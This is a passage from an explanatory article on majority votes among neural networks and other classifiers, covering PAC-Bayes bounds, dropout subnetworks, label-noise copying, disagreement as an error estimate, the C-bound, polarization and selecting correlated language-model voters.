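With a hidden layer, the voters are the possible patterns of hidden outputs. Three hidden units can produce eight patterns. If the drawn units output +1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the pattern (+1, +1, −1) has weight 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. Each pattern votes through the output layer, and the network's average output is the weighted sum of the eight votes. Each extra unit doubles the number of patterns, so Letarte and colleagues sample patterns at random when there are many. For deeper networks, they give each neuron a separate copy for every path from it to the output, which lets them calculate the average layer by layer.

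Averaging also solves a training problem. The output of a yes-or-no unit jumps, so its slope gives gradient descent nothing to work with, but the average over many such units is smooth. Letarte and colleagues train the network by minimizing an upper bound on its error. If the $n$ training examples are independent draws from the same source as future data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the training loss $\hat L$ and the true loss $L$ satisfy

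$$\operatorname{kl}(\hat L\,\|\,L)\le\frac{\operatorname{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $\operatorname{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution over networks from where it started, and $\operatorname{kl}$ is the same measure for two coins with biases $\hat L$ and $L$. The loss is the average share of votes cast for the wrong class. If $n$ is 10,000, $\operatorname{KL}(Q\|P)$ is 100, $\delta$ is 0.05 and 5% of the votes on the training set are wrong, the bound guarantees that at most about 8.9% of the votes on new data are wrong. As with any weighted vote, the majority's error rate is at most twice that, or about 17.7%.

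Letarte and colleagues report bounds tight enough to be informative on real data, with accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. Their guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, so it does not ensure that a class with 91% of the votes is right 91% of the time. The vote share on a single input also depends on the width of the bell curve, which is a modelling choice. If $w\cdot x/\lVert x\rVert$ is 1, the share is 0.84, and doubling the trained weights raises it to 0.98. The training objective penalizes large weights, so the strength of that penalty partly determines how unanimous the votes are.

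Later bounds don't require randomizing the network. *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes* (Biggs and Guedj, 2021) derives bounds for networks with one hidden layer that depend on the margins of the predictions, meaning how decisively the network classifies its examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (Biggs and Guedj, 2022) obtains informative bounds for such networks after ordinary training on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The method expresses the trained network as a PAC-Bayesian majority vote. These bounds also certify an error rate.

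### Subnetworks as voters

Another way to get voters from one network is to remove parts of it. Dropout, a training method, switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network can't rely on any one of them. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated passes of the same input use different units and can give different answers. Counting the answers gives a vote among subnetworks that share their weights.

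The share of runs that a class wins depends on how often units are removed. Suppose that the last hidden layer has 100 units, of which 52 push the output towards class A and 48 push it equally hard towards class B. If each unit stays on with probability 0.85, class A wins about 83% of the runs, with ties split evenly. If each stays on with probability 0.5, class A wins about 66%, although the network, the input and the training data are the same. The share can therefore be treated as a posterior vote probability only if the removal rate reproduces the spread of the posterior, and a rate chosen to improve accuracy may not do so.

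In *Modern Neural Networks Generalize on Small Data Sets*, Olson, Wyner and Berk (2018) looked for voters inside trained networks. They wanted to explain why very large networks do well on small, noisy datasets, and suspected that these networks work like random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees that each fit the training data closely and make partly different mistakes. Their networks had ten hidden layers of 100 units. The output before the final squashing step is a weighted sum of the 100 units in the last hidden layer. They split each of these 100 weights into $K$ parts, one per subnetwork, so that the subnetworks' outputs add up exactly to that sum.

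The search for the split used a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints. A random half of each subnetwork's weights had to be zero, so two subnetworks shared only a quarter of the units on average. Every subnetwork also had to classify all the training examples correctly. For some networks with few hidden layers, no split met both requirements.

In a test with two input features, points inside a small circle always had the positive label, and points outside it had that label 15% of the time. The network fitted all 400 training points and was 85% accurate on 10,000 new ones. Olson and colleagues split it into eight subnetworks that were 79% to 82% accurate, and the average correlation between the subnetworks' errors was 0.6. A majority vote of eight independent voters, each 80% accurate, would be right about 97% of the time. The full network was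 only a few percentage points more accurate than its subnetworks, partly because the noise in the test labels affects every voter alike.

They also compared networks with random forests on 116 real datasets, with a median of 601 training examples. The forest was more accurate than a network without dropout on 72 of them, but the average difference was only 2.4 percentage points, even though the networks had 155 parameters per training example on average. Dropout during training cut the difference to 1.5 points. They split the network into ten subnetworks when it fitted the training set perfectly and the dataset was large enough. The best of the ten was on average 6% more accurate than the full network on an Australian credit dataset, but less accurate on a tic-tac-toe dataset. Picking the best of ten scores favours the subnetworks in this comparison. One reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018)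 called the requirement of perfect training accuracy a fundamental weakness, because the method would work very badly on some datasets.

The decomposition is reasonable evidence that the last layer is redundant, but its votes can't measure confidence. The linear program accepts any split that meets the constraints, and different splits of the same network can give different votes. An output of 1 can be split into 0.5 and 0.5, which is a unanimous vote, or into 2 and −1, which is a tie. The constraints also force a unanimous vote for the given label on the training examples, even if that label is wrong.

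### The average over very many hidden units

The vote among hidden units looks most like statistics when a network is very wide. Consider a network with $N$ hidden units whose output is the plain average of theirs:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_*(x,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of unit $i$, and $\sigma_*$ is the function that the unit computes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Descours, Guillin and colleagues, 2026) studies such networks trained on a stream of fresh examples to predict a number. As $N$ grows, all training runs approach the same function. For finite $N$, the outputs of separately trained networks scatter around that limit in a bell curve whose variance is proportional to $1/N$.

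The usual way to measure this scatter is to train many networks. A handful gives a poor estimate: with five networks, the typical error of the estimated variance is about 70%. Descours and colleagues derive a formula instead. With learning rate $\alpha$, $B$ examples per training step and (rescaled) training time $t$, it is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\hat y(x)\bigr)\approx\frac1N\left[\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(0,\theta_0)\bigr)+\frac{\alpha^2}{B}\int_0^t \operatorname{Var}(Q_s)\,ds\right]$$

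The first term comes from the random starting weights $\theta_0$, and the second from the random choice of training examples. The function $f(s,\theta)$ measures how much a unit with weights $\theta$ at time $s$ influences the final output at $x$, including through its effect on the other units. At the end of training, $f$ is the unit's own output, and solving an equation backwards in time gives the earlier values of $f$. $Q_s$ measures how strongly a single example, seen at time $s$, shifts the final output.

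The formula also shows that hidden units behave like independent voters before training. At that point $f$ is the unit's output and the second term is zero, so the variance is the spread of the hidden units' outputs divided by $N$. One could then estimate the uncertainty from a single network, just as a pollster estimates the error of an average from the spread of the answers. During training, all the units respond to the same error in the network's output, so if some of them start too high, the others can compensate. The spread among the units of one network then no longer gives the variance between networks.

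Descours and colleagues tested the formula on one-dimensional regression, in which a network learns the curve $y=x^3$ between −1 and 1 from slightly noisy examples. As a benchmark, they trained 20,000 networks of 2,000 units each, enough to estimate the variance with an error below 1%. The formula requires the path that an infinitely wide network would follow during training, which they approximated with one network of 10,000 units. They repeated this calculation 16 times at 25 inputs. The results matched the benchmark's overall shape well, and they attribute the remaining differences mainly to the randomness of the 10,000-unit network.

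Each hidden unit in this test has only two weights, so the backward equation could be solved on a two-dimensional grid. A unit that reads a small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 785 weights, which is too many dimensions for any grid to cover. The equation also has to be solved again for every input of interest. Descours and colleagues present the experiment as a first check and leave practical problems to future work. *Fluctuations of Nonlinear Observables in Mean Field Neural Network Training* (Descours and Lacour, 2026) extends the theory to quantities calculated from the network, such as its loss or a physical constant estimated from its predictions. The result requires the quantity to vary smoothly with the network's output, which rules out a hard vote because it jumps when the output crosses the decision boundary.

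Even an exact value for this variance would not measure Bayesian uncertainty. Suppose that the sign of the output decides the class, that the limiting output on some input is 0.05, and that the bracket in the formula equals 1. Among separately trained networks with 100 hidden units, the positive class gets about 69% of the votes. With 2,000 units it gets 99%, and with 20,000 practically all of them. If the limit has the wrong sign on that input, the share of votes for the wrong class grows as the networks get wider.

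The second term reflects some uncertainty about the data, since another stream of examples would give a slightly different network. But in this theory the stream grows longer as the network gets wider, and each benchmark network saw 400,000 examples of a curve with a single input. If a network instead trains repeatedly on the same 600 patient records, the formula does not describe the uncertainty that comes from having so few records.

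### Infinite depth and the commonest label

If a network is infinitely deep as well as infinitely wide, its answer can become a majority vote with the training examples as voters. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) studies this limit for two classes. Once trained, such a network classifies a new input by comparing it with every training example through a similarity function called a kernel. For ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, all pairs of different inputs become equally similar as depth grows. Every training example then has the same influence, so the network predicts the most common training label for every input. With some other activation functions, the network copies the label of the nearest training example, and with a few carefully chosen ones, its error approaches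 the lowest possible as the training set grows.

If 600 of 1,000 training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, the ReLU limit classifies every picture as a cat. The training examples' vote share for "cat" is always 0.6, even for a photograph of a dog, so it is a constant forecast like the one in Lane's example.

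## What do votes measure when every network fits its training data perfectly?

Large networks can usually fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. A network that does so is called an interpolating network. Suppose that 20% of the cat pictures in a training set are labelled "dog". An interpolating network answers "dog" on each of those pictures, and the error usually spreads to similar pictures outside the training set. How far it spreads depends on chance details of training, so one network can label a new cat picture "dog" while another labels it "cat".

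Regularisation discourages a network from fitting individual examples, so it can prevent the network from learning the wrong labels and make it predict "cat" every time. Such a network is more accurate, but its vote no longer reflects the label noise.

### A label that is A 80% of the time

Suppose the label of an input is A 80% of the time and B otherwise. In the idealised case, each member reproduces this noise and votes A with probability 0.8, independently of the label and of the other members. The table compares a large ensemble of such members with one whose members have all learned to predict A, the more common label.

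| | Members that copy the noise | Members that always pick A |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share of A | 0.8 | 1 |
| Error of one member | 32% | 20% |
| Disagreement between two members | 32% | 0% |
| Error of the majority | 20% | 20% |

A copying member is wrong when it votes A and the label is B, or the reverse, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two copying members also disagree with probability 0.32, because the second member's vote has the same distribution as the label. The majority of a large ensemble almost always picks A, so its error is close to 20%, the probability that the label is B. With five copying members, the majority's error is still 23%.

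The two ensembles make equally good decisions, but only the one with worse members has a vote share that matches the label frequency. In the coin example, draws from the posterior fell in the second column, because they voted unanimously for a side that came up 55% of the time.

These error rates assume that the test labels are as noisy as the training labels. If the noise comes from careless annotators and the test labels are clean, A is always correct. A single member that copies training labels is then wrong 20% of the time, and the majority is almost never wrong, but the disagreement between two members stays at 32%. The vote share of 0.8 still estimates how often annotators write A, but it understates the chance that A is right.

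### Do trained networks copy noise at the right rate?

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They relabelled its 50,000 training images as "animal" or "object", then changed each cat's label to "object" with probability 30%. A network trained until it made no training errors classified roughly 30% of cats in new photographs as objects. Its answers for other animals were largely unaffected, although the training labels did not distinguish cats from other animals. In another test, they relabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another with probabilities ranging from 0 to 1. The best possible classifier would switch from the first label to the second when the probability passed one half, but the share of test images to which the network gave the second label closely followed the relabelling probability.

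Nakkiran and Bansal use the term distributional generalisation for this behaviour, in which a classifier's answers on new inputs have about the same distribution as its answers on the training set. An interpolating network's answers on the training set are the labels, so its answers on new inputs have about the same distribution as the labels, including their noise. Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this holds for any group of inputs that the same kind of network could learn to recognise from the same number of examples. A simpler, fully connected network did not reproduce the cat result because it cannot tell cats from dogs well enough.

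The effect doesn't require label noise. AlexNet, an older image classifier, is only 56.5% accurate on ImageNet, a photo collection with a thousand classes, 116 of which are varieties of dog. It labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, close to the true figure of 22.4%, even though it often gives that label to the wrong dogs.

The effect depends on interpolation. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, the network had not fitted the wrong labels and did not reproduce them on new images. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) similarly reports that networks come close to the best possible error early in training, and that the error rises once they begin to fit the noise.

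In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found real labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image did not fit some of these mistakes, but they also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels. An ensemble member that votes against a training label may therefore have rejected a wrong label or failed to learn an unusual image.

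These results concern groups of images, but a vote share is computed for a single input. For single inputs, Nakkiran and Bansal offer only preliminary evidence. They drew 5,000 MNIST digits, relabelled zeros as ones with probability 40%, and fitted the result perfectly with a kernel classifier. They repeated this 100 times with new samples and counted the classifiers' votes on each test digit. On average, the votes differed from the true label probabilities by 0.036 in total variation distance, which is the share of votes that would have to move to another class for the two to match. This is encouraging but not very informative about noisy inputs, because only about one test digit in ten is a zero and the other digits had clean labels.

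### Networks drawn at random from those that fit

Mathematical theory gives the same 32% for networks that no one has trained. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, consider networks whose connection weights are all 0 or 1, and draw one uniformly at random from those that fit the training set. This is a draw from a Bayesian posterior, but one that assumes that labels are never wrong. If random errors flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels regardless of the input, the expected error of the draw, measured on equally noisy labels, approaches

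$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

as the training set grows. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ this is 32%. If the noise can depend on the input, the theory gives only an upper limit, which is about 39% for the same amount of noise.

This is called tempered overfitting because the error falls between the best possible 20% and the 50% of random guessing. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* introduced the term, along with "benign" for models that fit their training data perfectly and still reach the best possible error, and "catastrophic" for those that do no better than guessing.

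The proof depends on how many weights a network needs to memorise the flipped labels. Harel and colleagues construct a network that needs about 0.72 binary weights per training example at 20% noise, which is close to the information-theoretic minimum. Fitting the noise therefore uses little more of a typical network's capacity than the information in the noise requires, which limits the damage to its other answers. Without noise, such randomly drawn networks are accurate. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that the number of examples they need for this depends mainly on the size of a small "teacher" network that could have produced the labels, and only weakly on the size of the network drawn.

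The noisy result needs at least 16 layers, with widths that grow faster than the three-quarters power of the number of examples. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical for real datasets.

The 32% is an average over single draws, so it doesn't determine how the draws would vote together. If every draw gives the less common answer on the same fifth of the inputs, all votes are unanimous, and each draw and the majority have an error of 32%. If each draw instead gives the less common answer on its own random fifth, the vote share is 0.8 and the majority's error is 20%. Two draws never disagree in the first case and disagree on 32% of inputs in the second, so the disagreement rate distinguishes the two cases.

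### Disagreement and test error

If two networks are each wrong on a fraction $e$ of inputs, they can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a fraction $2e$ of them. Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate halves of a dataset and found that the two disagreed about as often as each was wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same result for two networks trained on identical data. The table gives their averages over 100 ResNet18 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

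| What differs between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks share their data, disagreement is about three points lower than the error. Some gap is expected if they share some mistakes, but this one is small. Disagreement also tracked small changes in test error across networks of different widths, depths and batch sizes. So anyone with unlabelled images could estimate a network's error by training it twice and measuring how often the two results disagree.

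Most of these errors do not come from noisy labels, since Nakkiran and Bansal's ResNet18, trained on all 50,000 images, was wrong on only about 8% of test images. If 80% of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' experiment vote "dog", this means at best that about 80% of the pictures with such a vote show dogs. It does not mean that a fifth of people would call the picture something else. More training data would change the votes.

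Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the vote shares are calibrated for every class. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of votes for class $k$ in an unlimited ensemble. The condition is

$$P\bigl(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\bigr)=q \quad\text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q.$$

The proof is short for two classes. On the inputs where A has vote share $q$, two randomly chosen members disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. By calibration, A is the true label on a fraction $q$ of these inputs, and there a member is wrong with probability $1-q$. On the remaining fraction $1-q$, a member is wrong with probability $q$. A member's total error rate on these inputs is therefore also $2q(1-q)$. Since the disagreement and error rates are equal for each value of $q$, they are equal over the whole dataset.

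A weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, is enough. It pools the classes, so overconfidence in one can offset underconfidence in another. The average deviation from this condition limits how far disagreement and error can differ. Jiang and colleagues measured this deviation in ensembles of 100 networks. It was about 0.04 to 0.05 when the networks had different training data, and about 0.10 when they differed only in starting weights or data order. They don't prove why ensembles should be calibrated.

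The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose there are two classes. On half the inputs, the winner has 80% of the votes and is always right. On the other half, the vote is always unanimous but is wrong 12% of the time. A member's average error is (20% + 12%)/2 = 16%, and the average disagreement between two members is also (32% + 0%)/2 = 16%, although neither vote share matches how often the winner is right. Equal disagreement and error are therefore weak evidence that the vote share on a given input is the probability that the winner is right.

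Nakkiran and Bansal compared agreement with accuracy for a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two differed by 0.8 percentage points overall, but by an average of 13 points on single images. Votes can be calibrated despite such gaps. In the 80% example, two members agree 68% of the time, while a member is right 80% of the time if the label is A and 20% if it is B, so the gaps cancel only over many inputs.

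Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Disagreement is useful because it needs no labels, but checking that the ensemble is calibrated on a new dataset requires labels, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem holds for any classifier that outputs calibrated probabilities, even a single network, because the disagreement rate is the error rate that the vote shares predict.

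Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration carries over from one dataset to another, using 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both, calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. The regularity that Jiang and colleagues observed therefore holds in this test, but calibration error doesn't explain it well. Jiang and colleagues accept the circularity as a caveat, although they think calibration is a reasonable assumption for data from the same source as the training set.

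### Random forests and the labels of neighbours

People have long used vote shares as probabilities in random forests. Each decision tree in the forest splits the data repeatedly, each time by one feature from a small random selection. Splitting often continues until every end point, or leaf, contains a single training example. A new input follows the splits to a leaf and receives that leaf's label.

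Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, call it unprincipled to treat vote shares as probabilities, because the share of trees that pick a class need not be related to that class's probability. If the trees are nearly identical, the share is close to 0 or 1 however noisy the labels are. In their simulation of 1,000 examples with 50 features, only the first feature affects the label, which is 1 with probability 0.7 if that feature is positive and 0.3 if it is negative. The vote shares centre on 0.3 and 0.7 when the forest considers 30 features at each split, but are close to 0.5 when it considers only one. Both forests reach the best possible error of 30%, because a majority vote only needs the share to be on the correct side of one half.

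Their explanation is that the forest averages the labels of nearby training examples. If $w_i(x)$ is the fraction of trees in which example $i$ shares a leaf with the new input, and each leaf holds one example, the vote share of class 1 is

$$\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or 0. The share is a good estimate of the label probability only if the weight falls on examples with the same label probability as the new input. For an input with a positive first feature, a forest that puts all its weight on the positive side has an expected share of 0.7. If 40% of the weight falls on the other side, the expected share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Considering more features at each split makes it more likely that a tree uses the one that matters, which keeps the weight on the correct side.

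The formula also implies a limit to what adding trees can do. Suppose the label is A 80% of the time and 20 training examples near the input share the weight equally. As the number of trees grows, the vote share for A settles at the fraction of those 20 examples labelled A, which typically differs from 0.8 by about 0.09. Only more training data can reduce this error.

Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that interpolating networks behave in a similarly local way, but they prove their conjecture about copied noise only for a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example. On a fixed training set, every copy of that classifier casts the same vote on any given input.

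## How much does voting reduce error, and how many networks are needed?

A vote can correct a network's mistake only if enough of the other networks get the same input right. The tandem loss matters as well as the members' average error and their disagreement. It measures how often two randomly chosen members are both wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differ.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, measure disagreement between two members drawn independently, so a network is sometimes compared with itself. In an ensemble of five, this happens in one comparison out of five, so a disagreement of 9% means that two different members differ on 11.25% of inputs on average.

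Let $L$ be the average error, $D$ the disagreement and $T$ the tandem loss. With two classes, when two randomly drawn members disagree, exactly one is wrong, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Therefore $L = T + D/2$. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) use this identity in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* to explain that diverse voters help because, for a given average error, more disagreement means fewer shared mistakes. With more classes, two members can disagree while both are wrong, so $L - D/2$ is only a lower limit on $T$.

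The bounds below all use the same example. Five networks choose among ten classes, with an average error of 8% and a disagreement of 9%. The tandem loss is therefore at least 3.5%.

### Twice the average error, and the C-bound

As with any weighted vote, the majority's error is at most $2L$, twice the members' average error, whatever the number of classes. In the example, this bound is 16%. The average error alone cannot give a better bound, because the majority's error is almost twice the average when a bare majority of the members make the same mistakes and the others make none.

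The C-bound improves on this by taking shared mistakes into account. Let $W$ be the fraction of members that are wrong on a given input. Over all inputs, $W$ has mean $L$ and mean square $T$, so its variance is $T-L^2$. The majority can be wrong only where $W$ reaches one half, and a standard inequality limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can stray that far. If $L$ is below one half,

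$$\text{majority error}\le\frac{T-L^2}{T-L+\frac14}$$

If exactly 8% of the members were wrong on every input, the variance would be zero and so would the bound. With two classes and a disagreement of 9%, the bound is 14.0%. With ten classes, the bound also depends on how often members give different wrong answers, and a tandem loss of 5% would raise it to 19.8%.

Viallard and colleagues note that, with two classes, the C-bound is better than $2L$ only if the members disagree at least as often as they are wrong. If they disagreed 7% of the time instead of 9%, the C-bound would be 18%.

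Both bounds use the true values of $L$ and $D$, but in practice people have only estimates from a finite sample. Suppose that the 8% average error and 9% disagreement come from 10,000 labelled two-class examples not used in training, and that all votes count equally. One of the PAC-Bayesian versions that Viallard and colleagues use then allows for an average error as high as 9.2% and a disagreement as low as 7.9%. This raises the C-bound from 14.0% to 20.8%, which holds with 90% confidence. Earlier methods such as MinCq chose the voters' weights to minimize the C-bound on the training sample alone, which could make the guarantee useless, whereas Viallard and colleagues' algorithms minimize the guaranteed value instead.

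### Competent ensembles

The worst cases for these bounds are ensembles in which a narrow majority is often wrong. Theisen and others, whose result Kim and colleagues build on, exclude these ensembles with a condition called competence, which requires narrow wrong majorities to be no more common than equally narrow correct ones. For example, inputs on which 50% to 60% of the members are wrong must be no more common than inputs on which 40% to 50% are wrong, and the same must hold for every other width of the two ranges.

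A competent ensemble's majority is never worse than its average member, which already gives 8% in the example. With $K$ classes, its error also satisfies

$$\text{majority error}\le\frac{4(K-1)}{K}\left(L-\frac D2\right)$$

In the example this is 3.6 × 3.5% = 12.6%, which is better than the 16% of the first bound but worse than the 8% that follows directly from competence. With ten classes, the formula gives a bound below the average error only if disagreement is more than about 1.44 times the average error, or 11.6% here.

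Tied votes technically violate the condition. Kim and colleagues show that a slightly weaker condition is enough if a fixed rule breaks ties. In their experiments, they prevented ties by giving the networks' votes very slightly different weights.

### Polarization and the number 4/3

Kim and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by measuring how often a given amount of shared error produces a wrong majority. They define the polarization of an ensemble as

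$$\eta=\frac{P(W>\frac12)}{T}$$

On any input where more than half the members are wrong, $W^2$ exceeds one quarter, so the polarization $\eta$ is at most 4. Kim and colleagues give the example of an ensemble in which 75% of the members always answer 1 and the rest always answer 2. Its polarization is 0 if the true label is always 1, and 1.6 if each label is correct half the time. If the true label is always 2, the polarization is about 1.8, not the 3.2 that they report. Competent ensembles have a polarization of at most 2.

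Polarization is easier to interpret when the votes are calibrated. Suppose there are two classes and the winner, with vote share $s$, is right with probability $s$. The fraction of wrong votes is then $1-s$ with probability $s$, and $s$ with probability $1-s$, so its mean square is $s(1-s)$. The majority is wrong with probability $1-s$, and dividing this by the mean square gives a polarization of $1/s$ on such inputs. Over all inputs, the polarization is one divided by the average vote share of wrong winners. A polarization of 4/3 therefore means that wrong majorities hold 75% of the votes on average.

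Replacing the competence bound's implicit value of 2 with the actual polarization gives

$$\text{majority error}\le\frac{2\eta(K-1)}{K}\left(L-\frac D2\right)$$

With $\eta=4/3$, the bound is 8.4% in the example. The factor $(K-1)/K$ allows for wrong votes spread over all the wrong classes, but five voters can vote for at most five of them. Kim and colleagues replace the factor with $N/(N+1)$ for $N$ voters, which lowers the bound to 7.8%, just under the average error.

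Real networks tend to make similar mistakes. They might confuse a dog with another animal, but rarely with an aeroplane. Kim and colleagues therefore introduce a term $\varepsilon$, which limits how often two members give different wrong answers: half the frequency of such pairs is at most $\varepsilon L$. The bound becomes

$$\text{majority error}\le\eta\left[(1+\varepsilon)L-\frac D2\right]$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ and $\eta=4/3$, the bound is 4.7%. If two members give different wrong answers on 0.8% of inputs, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the bound is 5.2%. The largest $\varepsilon$ that ten classes allow, 0.44, would give a bound of 9.4%, which is worse than the bound for five voters.

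| Bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Twice the average error | 16% |
| Competence, using disagreement | 12.6% |
| Competence, average error only | 8% |
| Five voters, polarization 4/3 | 7.8% |
| No differing wrong answers, polarization 4/3 | 4.7% |

The last bound is useful only if the polarization is known in advance. With the smallest valid $\varepsilon$, the expression in brackets equals the tandem loss, and multiplying it by the ensemble's own polarization gives back the fraction of inputs on which most members are wrong.

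Kim and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the polarization is below 4/3 for ensembles of independently trained interpolating networks, which fit every training example. On CIFAR-10, they trained five networks for each of many combinations of architecture, width and batch size. The polarization was nearly constant across these settings for a given dataset, including CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same classes. Across several image datasets, all but one of the interpolating ensembles had a polarization below 4/3. Ensembles that had not fitted their training data were often above 4/3.

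One exception refutes the conjecture as a strict rule, so it is better read as a claim about most such networks. The theorem that suggested the number 4/3 doesn't explain the pattern. It limits the polarization to the larger of 4/3 and a value calculated from test examples, and with many examples that value approaches the polarization measured on them. The 4/3 comes from a technical step in the proof.

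### Predicting a large ensemble from three networks

If polarization stays near 4/3, only the tandem loss changes with the size of the ensemble. With $N$ members, one pair in $N$ consists of a network and itself, and such a pair is wrong together with probability $L$. Let $T^*$ be the tandem loss of two different networks. Kim and colleagues' prediction then amounts to

$$\text{majority error}\approx\frac43\left[T^*+\frac{L-T^*}{N}\right]$$

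Three trained networks form three pairs, which is enough for a rough estimate of $L$ and $T^*$ from labelled data. In the example, if no two members give different wrong answers, $T^*$ is 8% − 11.25%/2, or about 2.4%.

| Networks | Predicted majority error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 3.2% |

The predicted error is 3.17% plus 7.5% divided by the number of networks. Eight networks bring the error within one percentage point of the 3.17% limit and fifteen within half a point, while the computation for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of networks. The formula isn't meant for a single network, because the polarization of a single network is 1. It would give an error of 10.7% instead of 8%.

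Kim and colleagues compared such predictions with the measured error of ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1, MNIST, and sets of clothing images and handwritten Japanese characters. The predictions stayed close to the actual errors as networks were added, whereas the C-bound and the competence bound were far above even the average error. The ensembles had between 8 and 20 networks, so these tests are good evidence for the sizes people normally use but little evidence for ensembles of hundreds.

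### Shared errors set a floor

Under Condorcet's assumption of independent errors, the majority's error would fall to zero. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate what happens when errors overlap. Each voter $j$ has a hidden score for each question:

$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

$U$ measures how easy the question is for all the voters, and $\xi_j$ is random variation specific to voter $j$. Both follow a standard normal distribution. A voter is wrong if its score falls below a threshold, and this threshold determines its overall error rate. The correlation between two voters' scores is $\rho$.

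For a question of given difficulty, the errors are independent, so adding voters only makes the fraction of wrong votes settle at the probability that any one voter is wrong on it. If that probability is above one half, a larger committee is more certain to be wrong. The majority's error therefore approaches the frequency of such hard questions. For voters with accuracy $\alpha$, this is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt\rho}\right)$$

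where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The table compares independent voters with voters whose scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each voter is wrong 20% of the time.

| Voters | Error if independent | Error if correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 13.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11.7% |

The floor would be 4.6% for a correlation of 0.25 and 16.6% for 0.75. These are correlations between the voters' hidden scores. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the errors have a correlation of only about 0.29, and two voters are both wrong on 8.7% of questions, compared with 4% if they were independent. The polarization in this example is about 1.34, which happens to be very close to Kim and colleagues' number.

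Turkmen and colleagues assume that true and false statements are equally common and that voters err equally often on both. Under these assumptions, no way of combining the votes is more accurate than taking the majority, so the lower limit on error comes from the voters, not the counting rule.

### Choosing which models vote

Adding voters eventually stops helping, so the choice of voters matters. Turkmen and colleagues study this choice for language models that judge whether a statement is true, when the budget allows only $k$ of the available models to answer each question.

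If errors are independent, the $k$ most accurate models are provably the best choice, because a weaker model is equivalent to a stronger one plus random noise. For example, randomly flipping one third of the answers of a model with 20% error gives exactly the statistics of a model with 40% error.

When errors overlap, a candidate's score is the information its answer adds about the truth, in bits. If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, the score is the information the candidate's answer gives about the truth by itself, minus its overlap with the answers of the models already chosen, plus the overlap between its errors and theirs. A copy of a model already in the ensemble shows why the last part is added. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, its answer alone carries 0.28 bits. The overlap in answers is 1 bit and the overlap in errors is 0.72 bits, so the score is 0.28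 − 1 + 0.72 = 0, which is correct because a copy adds no information. Without the last part, the copy's score would be negative, and the method would penalize agreement far too much.

The selection method starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one with the highest gain. Turkmen and colleagues combine the chosen models with a lookup table that gives, for each pattern of answers, the label that was more common among earlier questions with that pattern. They used 80% of the questions to choose models and fill in the table, and tested on the rest. They repeated this over five random splits, three settings of the models' randomness and two runs of each.

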